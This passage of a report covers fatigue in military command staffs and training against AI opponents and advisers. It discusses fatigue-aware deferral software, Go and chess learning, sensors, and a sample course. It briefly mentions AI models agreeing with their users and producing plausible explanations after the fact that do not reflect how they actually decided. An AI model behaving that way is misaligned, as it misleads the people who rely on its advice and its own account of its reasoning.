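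A short estimate could preserve most of the benefit. Before opening the AI's analysis, a commander might spend two minutes writing down what the enemy will probably do next and what evidence would show that the current plan has failed. The commander should keep this estimate out of the AI's input, because a model that tends to agree with its user might repeat it. A tired commander may also write down yesterday's plan again, so the estimate is more useful for catching the AI's errors than the commander's own.

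A rested reviewer can catch errors that a tired officer misses. If the tired officer catches 60% of the two errors an hour and the reviewer catches 90% of the rest, only 0.08 an hour get through. This assumes that the two people miss different things. If neither knows that a sensor won't work in fog, the second check won't catch that error. The reviewer also needs to know what has been happening, and should see the evidence before learning that a colleague has approved the plan.

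None of the trials described here appears to have tested these remedies on tired command staffs. The remedies also take time, and a Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not have called for a rested colleague. For decisions that fast, safeguards have to be in place beforehand, through training on false alarms, better links to other units, and rules about when the system may recommend firing.

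### Software that models human fatigue

A more ambitious idea is to let software decide which cases a person should handle, based partly on how tired that person is likely to be. In the general method, called learning to defer, a program either answers each case or passes it to a human. Most versions assume that the human is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, an algorithm that drops this assumption.

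FALCON keeps a count, ρ, of the cases it has given to the human. The count rises by one each time the human takes a case and stays the same when the AI does. The human's accuracy first rises during a short warm-up, from a starting level w₀ to a peak:

accuracy = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / ρ_warm)²

After the warm-up it falls towards a floor, w_base:

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

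Here ρ_warm is the count at which the warm-up ends, ρ_mid is the count at which accuracy is halfway down from peak to floor, and k sets how steep the fall is. One of the example curves in the paper starts at 80%, peaks near 95% and has a floor of 50%. For a session of 100 cases, it gives these values:

| Cases the human has handled | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 25 | 91% |
| 50 | 73% |
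| 75 | 54% |
| 100 | 50% |

Suppose the AI has a 65% chance of getting a particular case right. The human is more likely than the AI to get it right after 25 cases, but less likely after 75. FALCON also has to account for future cases, because every case it gives the human now makes that person less accurate later. It may give the AI a case that the human would handle slightly better, so that the human is more accurate on a later case that the AI would probably get wrong.

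The program learns this by trial and error in simulated sessions. It receives a point for each correct final answer and is penalized if the human's share of the work leaves a set range. For example, the researchers set that range at 55% to 65% to have the AI handle about 40% of cases. The penalty grows as long as the share stays outside the range, so the program learns to bring it back. Across several image-classification datasets, FALCON was more accurate than existing methods at the same division of work, including with simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training.

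The experiments used simulated humans whose fatigue followed the kind of curve that the researchers had built into the problem. The results therefore show that the program can exploit a known form of fatigue, not that officers tire in that way. The model counts each case as one unit, whether it takes ten seconds or an hour, and allows no recovery within a session. It also leaves out time awake and the body clock, so an officer who had sat through the night without receiving a case would count as completely fresh at 4 am.

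Using FALCON in command raises two further problems. The program needs known correct answers to learn. The images had them, but a staff may never find out whether a plan it rejected would have been better. FALCON also gives the AI more work as the human tires. If an adaptive enemy has learned to beat the AI by then, a program that tracks only the human's decline will shift decisions to the AI at the wrong time.

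A safer use of the software would be to divide the checking among people. It could send the hardest checks to whoever has handled the fewest, and call for a replacement before anyone's expected accuracy fell too far. It would need sleep data as well as a count of cases, perhaps from a model like the one the Air Force added to its digital gameboard. The staff would also need to test the software by slipping a few recommendations known to be wrong into an exercise and seeing whether the tired reviewers it still rates as reliable catch them.

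## How should training against adaptive AI opponents be designed?

Planting wrong recommendations in an exercise tests officers, but it may not teach them well. Officers need feedback and rest to learn, whereas testing how they cope without rest requires the director to keep the game running. Combining the two in one long day will probably make both less effective, so the director should first decide whether each session is for teaching or testing.

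| Purpose | Length | Difficulty | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a skill | Under an hour of play at a time, over several days | Hard enough to cause mistakes that the player can understand | Adaptive, with changes that an instructor can explain |
| Rehearsing under fatigue | As long as the real duty, with its real shifts | Realistic, using skills the players already have | Adaptive |
| Assessing a player | Several games at the same time of day | The same for everyone | Frozen |

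The session lengths are judgements, but cognitive load theory explains why learners need shorter and simpler sessions. *Enhancing Decision-Making Under Pressure* (Margondai, Willox and Mouloua, 2025) summarises the theory, which John Sweller set out in 1988. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task, such as a battle with three fronts. Extraneous load comes from poor design, such as a menu that hides the fuel figures. Germane load is the effort of learning itself, such as working out why the enemy turned north. When the total exceeds what working memory can hold, performance drops quickly. A tired officer probably has less capacity, so a menu that was only annoying in the morning may leave too little for learning by evening.

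Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, apply similar reasoning to short paper exercises in which officers read a situation and write orders. They propose five steps:

1. An instructor shows novices a sample order.
2. Students write their own, and the instructor checks it against a list of components. An order that covers eight of ten scores 80%.
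3. Students choose among set answers and compare their choices with an expert's.
4. The instructor changes the situation and asks what they would do now, for example if they lost their air support.
5. Experts debate the merits of different plans.

Many courses go straight to the debate, which can overwhelm novices. The proposal rests on argument and has not been tested, but trying it takes few resources. The fourth step is also an easy way to practice for an adaptive opponent, because it makes students reconsider a plan they have just finished.

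However, harder practice is sometimes better. In many experiments, people remembered more when they spread the same study time over several days. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" for conditions that make practice go worse but improve lasting learning, such as mixing different kinds of problem. The difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. Much of this research used words, facts and simple skills, so it plausibly applies to command, but this hasn't been proven. If it does, four two-hour sessions a week apart should teach more than one eight-hour day. They would also avoid most of the fatigue.

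### What people learn from superhuman machines

The best evidence that experts can learn from a much stronger machine comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. They used the approach described earlier for poker, scoring each move against a strong program's choice:

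gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the human's move

The program supplies both estimates. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points.

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professionals could then study its moves, but their own play hardly improved over the next 19 months. Their play improved markedly after the open-source program Leela Zero appeared in October 2017. Leela Zero and similar tools showed how the program rated each position and how it would answer moves that nobody had played. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from seeing the program's reasoning rather than only its moves.

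That is a reasonable reading, but some of the gain may have come from practice, because open-source programs also gave professionals an opponent they could play at any time. Professionals doing military service, who couldn't use the programs, did not improve, but they are an imperfect comparison because they presumably had less time for Go. Leela Zero was the scoring standard, so copying its usual moves would reduce the gap even where those moves were no better than the alternatives.

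The players improved mostly in their first 50 moves, with no visible gain in moves 51 to 140. Openings are similar from game to game, so players can study them in advance. An officer who always starts a wargame from the same position might likewise learn to play the first hour well but little else. Instructors should vary the starting positions and sometimes begin in the middle of a battle.

Go players have also learned to handle more complicated positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence rose after 2008, when weaker programs were already improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. But in balanced positions, human error rates climbed through the later middle game as unresolved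 fights accumulated, while the error rates of a mixed group of programs seemed to stay low. The study didn't measure fatigue, which could account for part of the rise in human errors. Either way, an instructor can reduce a learner's load by limiting the number of unresolved fights at any one time.

Players may be able to learn from a machine by studying selected positions, without losing hundreds of games to it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and gave four top grandmasters example positions to study. All four did better afterwards. The group was very small, and practice may explain some of the gain, but the method would suit a staff college, where instructors could pick a dozen positions in which the AI chose something that officers would not have considered.

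### Learning the wrong lessons

The longer record of people training against chess computers includes a warning about fatigue. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared players who gained access to chess computers at different times, first in Western Europe from 1977 and then in the former Soviet Union from 1989, and found that access improved tournament results. The working version covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million games, while the Max Planck Institute's summary of the published version, also titled *Training with AI*, gives over 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

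Players who had trained with computers were worse at exploiting human blunders. Machines don't lose concentration, so the players had seen fewer such mistakes in practice. An officer who trains only against AI could similarly fail to notice that a human enemy's staff is exhausted and has left a flank open. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* recommends training with both machines and human partners.

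The benefits were also specific to what the machines did well. Early chess computers were better training opponents when the human played white, and players' results with white improved more than their results with black. Only players weaker than the machines of the day benefited. Officers who train against a wargame opponent that fights well at sea but ignores supply would probably improve their naval tactics and learn nothing about logistics, or even come to believe that logistics doesn't matter.

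Officers can also get better at beating one program without getting better at command. The human players in the 2015 poker match looked for Claudico's blunders every night, which was sensible in a contest but would prepare them poorly for a different enemy. Trainers can check for this by having trainees occasionally play an unfamiliar program or a person. If their scores rise only against the usual opponent, they have mostly learned its quirks.

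At the other extreme, an opponent that nobody can beat may discourage people. *Game AI Not Fun?* pooled 25 comparisons from nine studies and found that responses were 0.63 standard deviations stronger when people played a human than when they played a computer, across motivation, emotional arousal and pleasantness. For motivation alone, the difference was 0.44 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person facing a human would be more motivated than one facing a computer about 62% of the time.

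The effect on behaviour is less clear. Four of the comparisons recorded whether players chose to play again. One showed a clear preference for human opponents (0.59), but the other three showed little or none (between −0.05 and 0.19). The two studies that told players the computer was learning from them measured only brain activity, so the analysis couldn't include them. An opponent that visibly responds to a player might be more motivating than an ordinary computer, or more demoralising if it keeps winning. Officers on a course usually can't quit, so any loss of motivation would probably appear as less effort, which a director could mistake for fatigue.

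Officers who rely on AI advisers also risk losing skills they no longer use. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers using automation. Their manual control was rusty but largely intact. Their thinking had suffered much more, and they lost track of the aircraft's position, forgot the next step and failed to recognise faulty instruments.

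Macnamara and colleagues suspect that AI advisers could make skills decay faster because they take over more of the thinking, and that users might not notice because the joint results stay good. When they proposed this theory, they knew of no research that had tested it on AI assistants. Still, a simple precaution is to have officers play some games without an adviser and to measure what they have learned in those games. Good results with the adviser show how well the pair performs, which may be very different from what the officer has learned.

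### Should the game get easier when a player is stressed?

Some designers want the software to adjust the difficulty automatically, using sensors on the player's body. In 2025, Margondai and colleagues tested such a system on 171 computer-simulated "military agents" rather than people. Every 30 seconds, the software checked each agent's simulated heart-rate variability and skin response. When these indicated stress, it made the scenario 15–35% easier and displayed a breathing cue.

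The agents trained with this system scored an average of 87.3, against 75.8 for those with conventional training, an improvement of 15.2%. The paper also reports 24.9% less training time. These gains follow largely from the model's design, because its scoring penalised agents for exceeding the stress thresholds and the training system made the task easier whenever they did. The result shows that the software works as intended, but it can't show that officers would learn faster. They might even learn less if the game removed every difficulty they needed to overcome.

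*Adaptive Simulation-Based Training for Military Decision-Making* (Acevedo Diaz, Margondai and colleagues, 2025) was slightly more realistic because it used signals recorded from real people. It compared 110 simulated decisions with adaptive difficulty and 110 without. Accuracy was practically the same (0.800 and 0.805), as was the time per decision (3.47 and 3.49 seconds).

Heart-rate variability rose by almost exactly 10% in both versions, which looks like a fixed rule in the simulation. This contradicts the claim in the abstract that physiological recovery improved more in the adaptive version. The recordings came from people who were sitting exams or making and imagining movements. They never saw the wargame, so making it easier could not have calmed them.

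Adjusting difficulty to a player's results is a safer starting point than either system. Acevedo Diaz and colleagues cite a surgical simulator that did this and improved trainees' skills. A US Army memory test gets harder when a person scores above 80%, gets easier below 50% and otherwise stays the same. A wargame could use the same rule, though those limits suit a one-minute memory task and may need changing for a battle. It seems better to adjust a wargame's level between games, because an enemy that suddenly becomes weaker misleads the player about the tactic they have just tried.

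### What body sensors can detect

The US Army wants similar sensors in helicopters. Operator state monitoring would measure a pilot's heart, eyes and brain activity, and software would use the data to predict a fall in performance. When the prediction crosses a threshold, the aircraft would take over some tasks. In a wargame, the same system could trigger a break or a substitution.

*Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue* (Kelley, Vogl and colleagues, 2026) tested the first part of that chain on eleven Army helicopter pilots, ten of whom completed the 34-hour period without sleep. The pilots did laboratory tasks and flew a simulator under low and high workload.

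The sensors responded to fatigue much more consistently than to workload. Pupil diameter changed with fatigue in all five tasks for which the researchers compared the signals, while workload affected the bodily signals in only two. This agrees with the F-16 study mentioned earlier, in which bodily signals explained almost none of the variation in pilots' reported effort. Kelley and colleagues conclude that performance was the most reliable marker of both workload and fatigue.

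Pupil size also shows how a single sensor could mislead. Earlier research found that pupils shrink with fatigue and widen under high workload, so the two effects might cancel out in an officer who is both tired and overloaded. Light also changes pupil size, which matters in a command post full of screens.

The flying results suggest that making a game easier as soon as a player gets tired may be a mistake. In one comparison, tired pilots held their airspeed worse when workload was low, and the researchers saw some of them nodding off. In another, on landing approaches, tired pilots with a high workload performed worst. The manoeuvres differed from session to session, which may partly explain these contrasts. Still, a tired officer could quite possibly fall asleep during a quiet spell and be overwhelmed by a crisis an hour later.

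Several parts of the system remain unproven. According to the report, researchers haven't fully examined whether each signal is specific to one state, so a change that looks like fatigue might have another cause. They are still analysing whether the signals can predict a decline in performance, and nobody has settled how large a predicted decline should be to trigger action. In the laboratory, staff watched the sensors closely and adjusted them when needed, which won't be possible in the field. For now, a wargame director could collect the sensor data for research but shouldn't let it control the game.

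### Review after the game, or after sleep?

Go professionals improved once they could see a machine's reasoning, and the after-action review is the natural place to show officers the reasoning of an AI opponent. For a few important decisions, the software could show what the opponent predicted the officer would do, how it rated the alternatives, and when it changed its approach. This is easier with an opponent that calculates the value of each move, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards that may not describe how it chose.

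The Marine Corps is trying to use language models to guide reviews after training exercises. According to Military Times, Marine Corps University began using a modified version of the shooting game *Call of Duty 4* on its sergeants' course in Quantico, Virginia, in January. In the programme, called Research into Competency Acquisition with Novel E-gaming (R-CANE), one Marine leads a team of five others through a mission that can change without warning. In one level, the team clears an office building, then finds itself surrounded by the enemy and has to fight its way to an extraction point. Observers watch, and afterwards a language model trained on military policy writes questions for the team to discuss.

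At present the model seems to have little information about what happened in the game. Louis Hickman, who leads the research, says that feeding it automated assessments of the mission is a long-term goal. He also says that human review leaders are hard to provide at scale, so a model that generates decent questions could be useful when the alternative is no review. R-CANE has not yet been shown to improve decisions. Students take cognitive tests before the course so researchers can measure changes, and the Marine Corps wants more data before it expands the programme widely.

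Language models could be weakest at choosing what to review. In Global 21, AI tools described events well but were unreliable at picking out the decisions that mattered. A person, or a program that can calculate how much each decision worsened the outcome, should therefore choose which decisions to discuss. The model can then ask the questions, preferably without being given any sign of which answer the officer would like to hear.

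Trainers have good reasons both to review an exercise immediately and to wait. An immediate review captures details before they fade and before later events change how people remember what they were thinking. But people monitor their own errors less well after just two hours of hard work, and people who haven't slept have trouble remembering the order of events and learning from feedback. An exhausted officer could learn little from even an excellent review, or could become defensive and blame the software.

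The best compromise is probably to split the review. Before anyone discusses the game, players would spend 15 minutes writing down what they thought the enemy was doing, when they changed their minds and how sure they were. The game's log records the order of events. The group would analyse the game after a night's sleep. This is a judgement based on separate findings about memory and fatigue. After a short morning game, when players are still fresh, there is no reason to delay the analysis.

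### Training tired or training fresh

Military instructors sometimes argue that people should train tired because they will fight tired. This argument has some merit. Officers who have never worked through a night may not know how it will affect them, and the Navy personnel who stayed awake became more confident in their false alarms. A staff also needs to practise handovers between tired people, because handovers between rested people are much easier.

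The case against teaching *new* skills to tired trainees is stronger. To learn from an adaptive opponent, an officer has to notice an error, connect it to a change in the enemy's play and try something else. Sleep loss impairs each step. Tired trainees could also rehearse the wrong response for hours and remember it. Any gain in toughness would have to outweigh these harms. The long sleep-loss experiments described earlier measured how performance fell rather than whether anyone became more resistant.

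A sensible order is to teach officers the skill while they are fresh, check that they have learned it, and only then have them use it when tired. The exercise for tired officers should have relief staff and a known finishing time, since the artillery teams that expected 86 hours neglected more of their preparation early on. It should focus on what tired people can usefully practise, such as keeping the log, asking for a second opinion and handing over before their judgement fails.

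### A one-day course

The course below is for twelve officers who have slept normally. It aims to teach them to notice when an enemy changes its approach and when an AI adviser has stopped being reliable. It has four and a half hours of play and a short session the next morning.

| Start | Activity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Record sleep, take a ten-minute reaction test, learn the software from a worked example | Biggs and Anderson on starting with an example; timing is judgement |
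| 08:45 | First benchmark game, 30 minutes, no adviser; 15-minute break | Frozen-opponent control; length is judgement |
| 09:30 | Adaptive opponent, 50 minutes, with a warning when it changes | Cues helped people switch tasks in some experiments |
| 10:20 | Review showing the opponent's reasoning, 25 minutes; 20-minute break | Shin and colleagues |
| 11:05 | Adaptive opponent, 50 minutes, new starting position, no warning | Desirable difficulty; details are judgement |
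| 11:55 | Review, 20 minutes, then an hour for lunch | Judgement |
| 13:15 | Game with an AI adviser, 60 minutes, some advice faulty; 20-minute break | Navy and Berlin experiments; number of faults is judgement |
| 14:35 | Game against another officer, 50 minutes; 20-minute break | Gaessler and Piezunka on human blunders |
| 15:45 | Second benchmark game, 30 minutes, no adviser | As at 08:45 |
| 16:15 | Private written account, 15 minutes | Judgement |
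| 09:00 next day | Third benchmark game, 30 minutes, then group review, 60 minutes | Judgement, from evidence on fatigue and learning |

The 20-minute breaks are based on the pointing experiment described earlier, which is weak evidence. Officers should walk or eat during breaks and not check their messages. The 50-minute games are short enough to leave time for review, but no experiment has shown that 50 minutes is better than 40 or 70.

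The opponent in the benchmark games should be a frozen program that differs from the one in the lessons, so that officers can't raise their scores by learning the training opponent's quirks. The three games should start from different positions of similar difficulty, and a third of the class should play each position first.

Suppose the class averages 60 points in the first benchmark, 57 in the second and 66 after a night's sleep. The third score suggests that officers learned enough to gain about 6 points, and that fatigue lowered their afternoon score by about 9. Without the third score, an instructor would conclude that the course had taught nothing. Some of the final rise could also come from extra practice.

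Twelve officers are only just enough to detect a difference of that size. If each officer's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of a change in the class average is

√2 × 10 ÷ √12 ≈ 4.1 points

A 9-point change is a little over two standard errors, whereas a 3-point change could easily be chance. For a single officer, the standard error is about 14 points, which makes these games too imprecise for grading individuals.

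**Planted advice.** In the early afternoon game, the adviser makes 30 recommendations. The first 18 are sound. The opponent then changes its tactics, and four of the remaining 12 contain errors that an officer could discover, such as choosing an infrared weapon for a target under thick cloud. An officer who accepts three of the four bad recommendations and rejects two of the 26 good ones has a misuse rate of 75% and a disuse rate of about 8%.

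Instructors can learn little about one person from four faults, but the class as a whole has 48 chances to make a mistake. More faults would improve the measurement but make the exercise less realistic, because people catch more of a system's failures when it fails often. Instructors should reveal the planted faults once officers have finished their written accounts. Otherwise some will leave believing the real adviser is as bad as the one in the game. All the faults come after lunch, so instructors can't tell from the course whether fatigue caused anyone to miss them. A second class could play that game in the morning for comparison.

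Officers rate their confidence each time they accept or reject a recommendation, using the same 1-to-5 scale as the Navy personnel. Each rating takes a few seconds. In the review, each officer can see whether their confidence was lower when they were wrong. About every ten minutes, the software also asks them whether the enemy has changed its approach. If the enemy changes at 11:30 and an officer first reports it at 11:42, the delay is 12 minutes. This delay measures perseveration far more directly than the final score does. The question may prompt officers to look for a change, so the delay would probably be longer in a real operation.

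One day of training is convenient for officers who have to travel, but research on spaced practice suggests that they will forget much of what they learn. Two remote games, one a week later and one a month later, would help them retain it and show how much they remember. Officers who still notice when the opponent changes its behavior after a month are ready for an overnight exercise.
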